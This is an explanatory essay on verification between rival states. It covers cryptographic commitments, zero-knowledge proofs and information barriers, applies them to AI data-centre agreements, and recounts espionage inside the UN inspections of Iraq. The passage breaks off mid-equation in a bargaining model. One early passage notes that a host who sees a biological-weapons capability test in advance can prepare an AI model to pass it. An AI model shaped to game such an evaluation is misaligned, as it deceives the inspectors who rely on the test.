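# Verification between rival states when the inspector may also be a spy

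## What changes when the inspector may also be a spy?

Verification in arms control means checking that a state keeps an agreement it has signed. Governments have done it with satellites, cameras inside factories and inspectors who walk through missile bases and nuclear plants, and researchers now propose it for large AI data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) describes an ideal scheme as one that shows one party that another is following the agreed rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets safe. Protecting those secrets is hard because an inspector who can see a violation can usually see other things too, and every large state has an intelligence service that would like to know them.

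### Two roles and two failures

The *host* is the state that opens its sites to inspection and must show that it complies. The *inspecting state* does the checking, either with its own officials or through an international body. Technical papers call the host the prover and the inspecting state the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes these terms from computer security.

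In a mutual agreement, each state both sends and receives inspectors, usually under the same rules, so a clause that gives its inspectors more access abroad also gives the rival's inspectors more access at home. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) develop their theory for one state that might arm and another that monitors it, then show that similar results hold when both can arm and both accept monitoring. The inspecting side also has secrets to protect. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) gives the example of a test for whether an AI model understands biological weapons. The test itself may contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that sees it in advance can prepare a model to pass it.

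An inspection fails if the host cheats and nobody notices. *Soundness* is the property that a cheating host gets caught with at least a stated probability. An inspection also fails if the inspecting side learns more than the answer it was owed, and that extra information is called *leakage*. Baker and colleagues count any unauthorised access as a leak, so a secret that reaches only one foreign ministry counts as much as one published in the newspapers.

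*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) requires completeness, meaning that an honest host passes, in addition to soundness and low leakage. Without completeness, a device that showed a red light for every object would meet the requirements, because it would never miss a cheat and would reveal nothing, but it would be useless. The paper also says that worry about leakage has kept states from putting warhead authentication into practice for more than fifty years, which suggests that hosts do not consider leakage the lesser failure.

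### A locked building

Suppose an agreement bans a certain machine, and the host owns a locked building with 100 rooms. None of the rooms may contain the machine, but they hold lawful equipment that the host would rather keep secret.

The host could let the inspectors open every room and crate. Careful inspectors would then find the machine if it was there, but they would also learn about everything else in the building. If the host instead kept them out, it would reveal nothing, but the inspectors would have only its word that the machine wasn't there.

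A compromise is to let the inspectors pick ten rooms at random. A single machine then has a 10 percent chance of being found, which is not much of a deterrent. If the host has put machines in ten of the rooms, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 67 percent. Random choice therefore works better against large violations than small ones, and each extra room inspected exposes more of the host's secrets.

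Random sampling is more effective when the things to check are small and numerous. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a coded record of all the data that enters or leaves an AI data centre and checking a random sample later. If a fraction p of the records is false, k checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, a host that misreports one record in a thousand has a 96 percent chance of being caught, however many records there are.

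A more ambitious idea is to send a device into the building instead of a person. It examines every room, then lights a green lamp if it finds no banned machine or a red one if it does. Engineers call this kind of equipment an *information barrier*. It measures something secret but releases only an agreed result. In theory, it could detect violations as reliably as an inspector with full access while revealing almost no other secrets.

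But a host that builds the device can hide a switch that turns the lamp green, and an inspecting state that builds it can make it store what it measures. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes both abuses for nuclear warheads, where the host would try to pass off a harmless object as a real weapon. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) reports that people who work on such projects usually conclude that the host would supply the device. That makes it fairly easy for the host to confirm that nothing leaks (certification) but extremely difficult for the inspecting side to confirm that the readings are genuine (authentication). Building the device jointly does not solve the problem, because one side will still have been the last to hold it.

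### How secrets get out

The answer the parties agreed to share can reveal more than they intended. If a treaty allows 100 machines and the inspectors report 73, the inspecting state's military planners learn that number too. Yes-or-no answers also reveal more as they accumulate, and the answers to twenty well-chosen questions are enough to single out one possibility among a million.

Even a missing verdict can leak information. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a design in which computers belonging to both sides must agree on a verdict before it leaves the host's building. A machine rigged to produce a wrong verdict could prevent any verdict from coming out, and its makers would learn one bit, a single yes or no, from the failure. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults, with an investigation if they exceed it.

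Inspectors can also learn secrets from what they see on the way to the thing they are checking. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives the example of a person sent to look at a battleship, whose host will worry about what else they see at the naval base and even about the dust that collects on their shoes. The host can fix the route and length of the visit and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it cannot fully control where the inspector looks or establish what they remember. Even an honest inspector picks up *collateral information*, useful facts exposed as a by-product of the check, and colleagues at home will ask about it.

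Instruments are easier to restrict than people, at least in principle. Two states can agree on a fixed camera's resolution and where it points. Harack makes a similar case for computer code, since both sides can read every byte of it and it can be written to retain no data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a human inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A walk through a data centre would therefore give away little about what the computers are doing, but it would also catch little cheating. The inspecting state has to bring equipment, which raises the question of who controls it.

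The remaining way for secrets to get out is through staff or devices that secretly serve an intelligence service. Coe and Vaynman mention spies among the inspectors who might recruit sources or organise a coup, and intelligence services worked inside the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* states that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. An agreement can therefore work despite some spying, perhaps mostly where each side has a similar chance to spy.

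Cryptographers call a verifier *malicious* if it departs from the agreed procedure to learn more. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to steal the host's data, and suggests that the host insist on inspection teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another. A host may also demand to know exactly how a foreign instrument works before letting it in. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that the inspecting state may have to disclose some of its own technical abilities to meet this demand.

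### Commitments

A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. For each room, the host writes down the contents, for instance "Room 14: two lathes, one furnace", adds a long random number, and puts the whole text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The host gives the inspecting state only the code. If the inspectors later ask about Room 14, the host hands over the text and the random number, and the inspectors repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the code they were given.

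The host cannot have changed the entry in the meantime, because nobody has a practical way to find two texts that give the same code. The inspectors cannot read the entry from the code. Without the random number, they could guess likely contents and hash each guess until one matched.

If the host commits to a separate code for each of the 100 rooms, the inspectors can then choose their ten rooms, and the entries for the other ninety stay sealed. The commitment prevents the host from changing an entry later, but someone still has to look inside a room to check whether its entry is true.

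Philippe and colleagues use a commitment to make a pass/fail device more acceptable when the inspecting state has built it. The host takes custody of the device, runs it on its own objects while the inspectors are present, and commits to the results without releasing them. The host then owns the device and can test it or take it apart. It hands over the results once it is satisfied that the device did only what it was supposed to do. The protocol guards against a device that, even in a radio-proof box with only a pass/fail output, could produce a planned sequence of passes and fails to answer a different question, unknown to the host. How well this protects the host depends on its ability to find the trick during its tests.

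### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. As Philippe and colleagues put it, the verifier can do nothing after the proof that it could not have done by simply believing the claim.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, gives the usual illustration. Alice has two bags of marbles, with 37 in each, say. She wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair and picking a new number for each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If every pair matches, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. Bob then counts those two buckets and finds 5,249 marbles in each. The bags must have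 held equal numbers, but Bob does not know whether the buckets started with 5,212 marbles or 5,100, so he cannot work back to 37.

Now suppose the bags hold 37 and 30. To hide the gap, Alice needs one pair of buckets that differ by seven, and she has to hope Bob leaves exactly that pair uncounted. Her chance is one in ten, or one in a hundred if Bob asks for a second round. The random numbers must be large compared with the bags, since a total near the edge of the possible range would give Bob a hint. Glaser and colleagues therefore claim only that Bob learns "arbitrarily little", rather than nothing.

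The marbles stand for counts in a radiation detector. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) reviewed the proposal and found the cryptographic idea a useful model, but thought that the direct analogy with arms control breaks down quickly. Cryptographic protocols cope with faults through many repetitions, which Philippe and colleagues concede can be too costly in a physical inspection.

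The proof also covers only the statement in question. Two bags may hold equal numbers and both be wrong. Similarly, comparing a warhead with a reference object depends on whether the reference is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) gives this caution for every method of that kind. The proof promises secrecy to an honest host, but a host that departs from the protocol may expose part of what it wanted to hide.

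### Inspectors and targets

A host that keeps every rule still has a reason to fear inspection, because the inspecting state might one day attack it. If the agreement collapses, the inspectors will still know what they saw. An officer planning a strike on an inspected building would want to know where it is, how thick its roof is, where the power comes in and which room holds equipment the host could not replace. Coe and Vaynman observe that an inspection meant only to confirm that a base has no banned weapons may make the base easier to attack.

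Better instruments do not remove all of this danger. To show that none of its bases holds a certain weapon, a host must say where the bases are, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that this gives the adversary a list of targets. The *transparency-security trade-off*, the problem that access which reveals cheating can also reveal weaknesses, has no technical remedy here, because inspectors need the same locations an attacker would. The harm depends on what the adversary already knew. If satellites have photographed a base for years, its location is no longer secret, and inspectors learn only what is inside the buildings.

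Iran is a current case. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in 2025. Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, said Iran had no plans to let the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, into the damaged facilities. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reports the refusal alongside the threat of further attack. It also reports the argument of Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring would reverse cause and effect. A government that expects more bombing has an obvious motive to keep foreigners from surveying what survived. It would also refuse if it had something to hide, and outsiders cannot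 easily tell which motive explains the refusal.

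## What did intelligence services do inside the UN inspections of Iraq?

Iraq made a similar complaint about its inspectors in the 1990s, and American officials later confirmed part of it. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council set ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 that required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear work, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, led UNSCOM until mid-1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, took over.

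UNSCOM's inspectors could arrive anywhere in Iraq without notice, take samples, question officials, copy documents and photograph the country from the air, and Iraq had no right to refuse. According to the Arms Control Association, the UN resolution also put the burden of proof on Iraq by requiring it to declare its weapons programmes in full, and it linked the end of economic sanctions to Iraq's compliance.

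Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), Duelfer, the American who was UNSCOM's deputy head from 1993, calls the process coercive disarmament rather than arms control. No Iraqi inspectors toured American bases in return, so Iraq could not respond to espionage by using its own inspections to spy, as the Soviet Union could.

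### Staff and equipment on loan

Duelfer recalled that UNSCOM's first staff did not even have maps of Iraq. The United States supplied maps, briefings and a U-2 spy plane with its crew. The plane cost about $7 million a year, which the UN never paid. More than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years (Weiner 1999, *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*), many of them on loan from governments.

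UNSCOM would ask a government either for a named expert or for someone with certain skills, whom the government would then choose. The person sent often came from the armed forces or an intelligence service. Duelfer did not find this surprising, noting that the Red Cross does not employ ballistic missile experts. Every inspector signed a contract that forbade taking instructions from a government or passing on information without permission, but Duelfer called the system imperfect. He told an interviewer that "frankly, a lot" of UNSCOM's information reached governments through their nationals.

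UNSCOM had to share some information to get help. If it wanted Russian engineers to assess an Iraqi missile engine, it had to show them the engine. Inspectors on their way into Iraq could also stop in Bahrain at an office named Gateway, where the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia offered maps, cameras and secure rooms in which to plan surprise visits without Iraqi agents listening. Some inspectors talked to Gateway's staff again on the way out, and Duelfer did not doubt that the four governments learned something.

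Other countries took part too. TIME reported, based on interviews with intelligence and military officials, that Russia sent a senior KGB officer to join the inspectors. Israeli experts began meeting UNSCOM's staff in New York in March 1994. They could discuss the missiles Iraq had fired at Israel during the war, and they also knew a good deal about how Iraq's security services worked.

### What Iraq hid

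UNSCOM concentrated at first on missiles and chemical weapons, which Iraq clearly had, and it employed no full-time biologist until 1994. Its staff then found records showing that Iraq had bought tons of growth medium, the material in which laboratories culture bacteria, whereas hospitals buy it by the kilogram. Iraqi officials said that uneducated clerks and supervisors had each rounded the order up, an excuse that Duelfer nicknamed the "progressive idiot theory".

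In the spring of 1995 Iraq offered to satisfy UNSCOM on biology if Ekeus gave it a favourable report in June on missiles and chemical weapons. Ekeus delivered a sufficiently positive report over the objections of Duelfer and others. In July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme, but said it had never put the agents into weapons and had destroyed everything before the war.

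That account lasted a month, until Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the director of much of the weapons work, defected to Jordan in August. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they rushed to hand over a large store of documents from Kamel's chicken farm. Gaps in the documents convinced UNSCOM that Iraq was still holding material back. In November, Jordan acted on information from UNSCOM and intercepted missile guidance systems on their way to Iraq.

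Iraq had deceived the inspectors for four years, and UNSCOM had reported favourably on it only weeks before learning of the deception. Ekeus did not want to be fooled again. Kamel also identified the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, both of which protected Saddam, as the organizations that did the hiding.

Ekeus approved an investigation of the concealment itself. Nikita Smidovich, a Russian, led it at first, and Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer, later became its best-known figure. According to Duelfer, the inspectors hoped to catch Iraq moving banned material or, if that failed, to become such a nuisance that Iraq would give up. Their first inspection of this kind took place in March 1996. During the second, in June, Iraqi guards kept them out of three sites belonging to the two security bodies, and anti-aircraft crews aimed at UN helicopters.

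The Security Council condemned Iraq and sent Ekeus to Baghdad, where he agreed that Iraq could declare a site sensitive. Inspectors would then wait outside for a senior official to arrive, about an hour and a half in the Baghdad area, and only a few of them could enter. Duelfer thought this gave away the right of immediate access, but by his account Ekeus considered it the best deal available.

Iraq spied on the inspectors as well. When inspectors got lost on the way to a supposedly secret destination, their minders, the Iraqi officials who accompanied each team, sometimes gave them directions. When Kamel met Ekeus in Jordan, he demanded that UNSCOM's Syrian translator leave the room, because Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator for information. Duelfer was unsure that this was the right man, but later concluded that Iraq had paid another person on the UN payroll. UN personnel rules made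 it almost impossible to dismiss someone on the payroll, whereas UNSCOM could send an inspector on loan home in two days.

### The scanners

Ritter came up with the plan to listen to the security forces' radios, and in 1995 he asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman reported this in the *Washington Post* on January 8, 1999, and Klevnas reproduced their article for a mailing list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*.

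The inspectors worked out which frequencies the security bodies used and recorded their coded traffic, which included warnings that a team was on its way and orders to hide material. The recordings had to go to Britain, Israel or the United States for decoding and translation, so the inspectors learned of the warnings too late to use them that day, but the recordings helped UNSCOM understand how the concealment worked. According to TIME, the British analysts found 99 percent of the conversations useless.

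Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, said he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons could also produce information helpful in tracking Saddam. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) quotes a September 1996 memo in which Ekeus complained to John Deutch, the head of the CIA, that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and had received none of the data. The memo is good evidence that Ekeus had authorised the eavesdropping, and that within eight months he believed American agencies were keeping its results from him.

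In March 1998 the United States took over. American officials said the portable equipment had become too dangerous for the people carrying it. Ritter said the United States pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control of the material. He also told Vest and Madsen (1999), in an interview for *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that the British withdrew their staff when the Americans would not explain how they meant to use the data.

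TIME reported that agents of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and hid automatic listening devices in ordinary-looking objects. The devices sent their recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic eavesdropping. Vest and Madsen point out that newspapers disagreed about the details, with one describing a single CIA spy and another several military agents. The takeover itself is better established, because American officials confirmed it anonymously.

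Under the new arrangement, only Butler and Duelfer received intercepts, and the NSA gave them partial transcripts, whereas the Israelis had provided complete ones. The United States kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government. American officials told Lippman and Gellman that UNSCOM had received everything relevant to its work, and that the material they kept had been of little use against the regime. UNSCOM could not check either statement. At one point its staff grew so suspicious that American officials invited them to NSA headquarters to look at the raw material.

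Ritter gave a harsher account, telling Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that UNSCOM had received no briefings from the new system by the time he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM, partly because of an investigation into whether he had given classified information to Israel. A statement published by The Washington Institute responds that his exchanges with Israel followed the instructions of UNSCOM's chairman. Both sides could be right about the briefings, since Ritter would not have known what Butler and Duelfer received.

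Ritter also described a conversation with an Australian specialist who ran the equipment in Baghdad that summer. The specialist worried about the volume of data and the lack of feedback, and thought the operation went beyond UNSCOM's task. Ritter is the only source for this account.

Meanwhile the United States was restraining the inspections. *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie, 1998), a newsletter hostile to the Clinton administration, summarises *Washington Post* reports that American officials asked Butler in January 1998 to call off a search of the Special Security Organization's headquarters. In the spring they decided to slow UNSCOM's most controversial work. The listening therefore expanded while the searches it was meant to support became rarer.

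Duelfer later defended the eavesdropping in principle. The Council had let UNSCOM use a U-2 to photograph Iraqi convoys fleeing from inspectors, and he saw no difference between collecting light and collecting radio signals. This argument is persuasive for the period when UNSCOM's own inspectors made the recordings, but it does not cover the 1998 arrangement, in which one member state chose the frequencies, decoded the signals and decided what the inspectors would get.

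### Denials in January 1999

The story broke on January 6, 1999, three weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Anonymous advisers to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had directly helped the United States create an eavesdropping system. Annan's spokesman denied it the same day in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). He said that Annan had no evidence of any kind, only rumours, and was not pressing Butler to resign.

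Politics could explain both versions. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) cites people who said that Annan's team wanted Butler gone but could not risk an open quarrel with the United States. The advisers published none of their evidence, so their claims add little to what American officials admitted two days later.

Butler rejected the charge outright. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes him as saying that UNSCOM had accepted and used help only in pursuit of disarmament. He told Gellman that he had never approved assistance that would serve a member state's "unilateral purposes". That denial covers only what Butler approved, so it could be true even if the NSA put the recordings to other uses. He also denied to Lynch that he had let the Americans take charge of the operation, but the American officials' own account supports Ritter on that point.

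In the administration's first denial, James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said that, as far as he knew, American officials and UNSCOM's staff had never gathered intelligence together "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko noted that this did not rule out an operation with a lawful purpose and a useful by-product. Officials soon described the operation that way, and blamed Iraq for using the same men to guard its weapons and its president. One White House aide told TIME more bluntly that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

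### The antennas in the camera relay

Two months later, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported a more serious allegation, that American intelligence had also hidden equipment in UNSCOM's camera network, this time without asking UNSCOM.

UNSCOM began installing cameras at Iraqi weapons plants and laboratories in 1993, and the system eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the cameras' tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. American technicians built and maintained the relays. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relays that could pick up microwave signals.

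Iraqi commanders used microwave links to talk to their infantry and armoured units. These links send a narrow beam from one hilltop to another, which is hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites but much easier from a relay station on the ground near the beam. The intercepts covered ordinary military business, which interested American planners but had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. One UNSCOM inspector said the inspectors had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

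An American official told Gellman that the United States did not simply rely on the scanners because it wanted access that did not depend on a multinational body. Officials had considered the damage that discovery would do to arms inspection, but judged that discovery was unlikely and that the conflict with Iraq was important enough to justify the risk. They told neither Ekeus nor Butler. Sources said the CIA informed Duelfer so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere.

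Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. In his interview the following year, he said that apart from one or two late exceptions, governments had not inserted people into UNSCOM's staff, since UNSCOM had requested the people it received. That may be literally consistent with Gellman's report, because UNSCOM had asked for technicians and, by Gellman's account, the United States sent technicians who were also spies.

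The evidence is weaker than for the scanners because Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and on documents that the newspaper did not publish. But his account includes many details that can be checked. The chief designer made repeated maintenance visits between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little that its director of operations, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force, clashed with him until Washington recalled one of the two men. UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic when U-2 aircraft passed overhead. Sources also said that an Iranian agent reported the transmissions to Tehran, that Britain intercepted the report, and that the NSA did not answer a British request for an explanation.

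Ekeus did not believe the story. He said the relays stood in the open and Iraqi counterintelligence took them apart all the time, so its technicians would have found anything out of place. He also recalled that when American team leaders reported directly to Washington in 1991, he objected and stopped it. His technical point should be taken seriously, but Gellman's report does not describe the antennas in enough detail to settle it. Butler's spokesman said he knew nothing of the matter. Associates quoted Butler as saying privately that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

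In January a senior administration official told reporters that the United States did not put people on UN teams to act as its agents, but in March the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA all declined to repeat that denial. Rubin would neither confirm nor deny the report, and added that Iraq was a unique case that set no precedent for other inspections.

Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this operation from the scanners because UNSCOM did not know about it and because it collected information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate. If Gellman's sources were right, the relays were a real example of the rigged device that worries designers of warhead inspections. Iraq had consented to the relays and had them within reach of its engineers for years, but still failed to certify that they did only what they were supposed to do.

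### Did inspections help to choose bombing targets?

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq from December 16 to 19, 1998, in Operation Desert Fox. The official aim was to weaken Iraq's ability to make banned weapons and threaten its neighbours. William Arkin, an independent defence analyst, obtained the target list. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), he sorted the 100 targets as follows.

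| Kind of target | Number |
|---|---|
| The regime itself: palaces, secret police, guards, transport units | 49 |
| Air defences | 35 |
| Chemical, biological and missile facilities | 13 |
| Republican Guard bases in the south | 3 |

About 20 of the targets had to do with Saddam's personal protection, compared with two in the whole air campaign of 1991. Planners had picked out individual barracks and even the Special Security Organization's computer centre. Arkin states that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders pilots and missile crews used to attack them.

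He had corresponded with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning, but he doesn't name any of them as the source of this claim or quote from any folder. The list proves that the planners knew a great deal about Saddam's guards, but not where they learned it. Lynch noted that the bombs hit organisations UNSCOM had been investigating and the home of Abid Hamid Mahmoud, who ran both the concealment and Saddam's security. Even so, Lynch called the use of the intercepts in targeting unclear. American officials conceded to TIME that the hidden devices had recorded details of possible bombing targets, but said this had helped only moderately, given everything else the United States had aimed at Iraq.

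The connection is easier to see for the missile factories. Arkin reports that UNSCOM's cameras monitored all of the suspected plants on the list, and that its inspectors had catalogued machines Iraq could not replace. Ordinary, lawful inspection produced this information without any hidden antenna, and it was available to any government whose experts had served on the teams.

The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, also insisted on bombing only sites that his staff had identified with high certainty. Planners left out suspected chemical and biological production sites because they could not locate them precisely enough. Under this rule, a factory that Iraq had opened to cameras was easier to attack than one it had hidden. Knowledge from the inspections therefore probably shaped the target list, though it remains unknown how much of that knowledge came from eavesdropping.

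### Why did Iraq obstruct the inspectors?

After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Coe and Vaynman say it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Yet Iraq's worst confrontations with the inspectors came between 1996 and 1998, when there was little left for them to find and Iraq had a strong financial reason to prove it.

A popular explanation, "deterrence by doubt", is that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to suspect he still had the weapons, so he could not let inspectors establish the truth. *Beware of Dog*, an essay that draws on the FBI's interrogation of Saddam after his capture, defends this explanation and treats his behaviour as one of the biggest bluffs in recent history.

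The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues instead that Saddam was protecting his own life and government. Coe and Vaynman summarise his evidence. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Almost every obstructed visit involved the palaces or the security bodies. In tapes captured after the invasion, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security.

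The timing supports Koblentz. Vest and Madsen, citing a book by Andrew and Patrick Cockburn, describe a CIA-backed coup attempt that collapsed in June 1996, after Iraqi counterintelligence had identified most of the plotters and captured a satellite communications device the CIA had given them. That same month, Iraqi guards turned UNSCOM away from the three security sites. A government uncovering a CIA-backed coup was unlikely to welcome a study of its bodyguards by inspectors who relied on American support.

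Duelfer recalls that in 1994 UNSCOM wanted to film the gate of a weapons facility, but the camera's cable was too short. Iraqi officials objected to a telephoto lens because it would see outside the fence, and offered instead to move the gate and the wall closer to the camera. Iraq apparently tolerated close observation of a declared plant but was very concerned about inspectors seeing what lay beyond it.

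The pattern of blocked sites does not settle why Iraq kept inspectors out. The Special Security Organization guarded both Saddam and weapons secrets, so Iraq would have blocked the same sites if it had been hiding weapons documents. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated after the invasion, concluded that Saddam wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons while appearing to cooperate in order to win relief from sanctions. That aim also gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors away from its files and scientists. The tapes are better evidence because they record what the leadership said in private, but Saddam could have both feared a coup and hoped to frighten Iran.

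Deterrence by doubt is hard to reconcile with Iraq's repeated requests for a certificate of disarmament, which would have removed the doubt. In August 1998 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, demanded that Butler declare Iraq disarmed, and broke off cooperation when Butler refused. Saddam may have wanted official certification for the Security Council while leaving Iran suspicious, but Iraq's conduct at the security sites prevented that certification.

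Neither explanation accounts for the years before 1995. Iraq was then hiding a real biological programme, and UNSCOM had not yet begun to investigate the security bodies. Koblentz's argument is about the late 1990s, and for those years it fits the evidence better than the bluff explanation does.

Duelfer adds a motive compatible with both. He concluded from private conversations with Iraqi officials that by August 1998 they no longer believed the United States would ever agree to lift the embargo. Further cooperation would then have exposed Saddam's guards and gained Iraq nothing.

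### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq had barred the inspectors before any newspaper described the eavesdropping in detail. It banned inspections on August 5, 1998, and the remaining monitoring on October 31, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad just before the December bombing, and Iraq then refused to discuss their return until sanctions ended.

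The revelations made it much harder for inspectors to return under UNSCOM. Russia and China called for Butler's replacement, and France wanted inspectors who were not on loan from governments. On February 4, 1999, Butler announced that he would not seek another term. In FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam*, Ritter blamed the failure of the inspections on CIA infiltration and a lack of support from the United States and the Security Council. Duelfer thought the process had been prone to fail from the beginning, because a single determined government could outlast a coalition whose members wanted different things. France and Russia were already eager to resume trade with Iraq.

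A UN panel reviewed the inspectors' work in March 1999. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it was not neutral. According to Springer, the panel found that the inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes but that important gaps remained, above all in biology. The panel recommended monitoring at least as intrusive as before and urged UNSCOM to rely on UN employees wherever possible. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, which adopted stricter rules on staff and intelligence. Iraq did not admit the new commission's inspectors until November 2002.

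## Why would a state refuse an inspection that works?

By the late 1990s Iraq had little left to hide, yet it still kept inspectors out of its most sensitive buildings. Most theories of arms races blame the failure of arms control on fear of cheating, since no government will limit its weapons if a rival can secretly build more. Coe and Vaynman object that inspections should resolve this fear, because weapons are physical things and a host that means to comply can let inspectors look. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, so rivals should often prefer a limit with good inspections to an arms race. To explain why such agreements are rare, Coe and Vaynman propose a model in which a host may refuse good inspections to protect its own safety.

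### The bargaining model

The model is a game between an inspecting state, A, and a host, B, which might arm. They are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in each period. The game can go on forever, but both players discount the future by a factor δ below 1, so the whole dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ = 0.9.

Each period runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a division or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The costly action ends the game.
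2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B has accepted, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone can see a success, and from then on A has to make B better offers.
4. If B tried and failed, A may receive a signal that B tried.

A's chance of detecting an attempt depends on whether B is open. If B is closed, A has only its spies, intercepted messages and satellites, which detect an attempt with probability τ_c. If B admits inspectors or reports on its own activities, the probability rises to τ_o.

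Opening to inspection also changes what would happen in a conflict. Let W_c be what A can expect from fighting or out-arming B if B stays closed, and W_o what A can expect if B is open. W_o is at least as large as W_c, because inspections may have shown A where to strike. For the same reason, B's prospects are no better when it is open, and may be worse.

Without a deal, B stays closed to inspectors and arms itself, and A either tolerates this, arms in response or attacks. All of these outcomes waste resources. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A makes it more generous offers, which stop if A catches B cheating.

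### A floor and a ceiling

B will keep the deal only if cheating does not pay. For a deal without inspectors, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the surplus, which is what remains of the 1/(1 − δ) after each side receives what it would get without a deal. It is the most A can give B as a reward for good behaviour. B loses this reward if its cheating is discovered, which happens when the attempt succeeds (probability λ) or when it fails and A detects it (probability τ_c(1 − λ)). G is how much better off B would be armed than caught and punished, so the right-hand side is the expected gain from one attempt, minus its cost.

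Better detection makes the condition easier to meet, and τ_min is the lowest detection rate that meets it. If satellites and spies can reach that rate, the two sides can sign an agreement without inspections, as the naval powers did for battleships between the world wars. If they can't, B must allow inspections, and the detection rate when B is open, τ_o, replaces the rate when B is closed, τ_c, in the condition. The values of S and G also change, because A could now punish B while B is exposed.

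An open host faces a new danger, because A might prefer attacking it to keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a second condition:

1 + δW_o − k + δ[λW_n + (1 − λ)V_c] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

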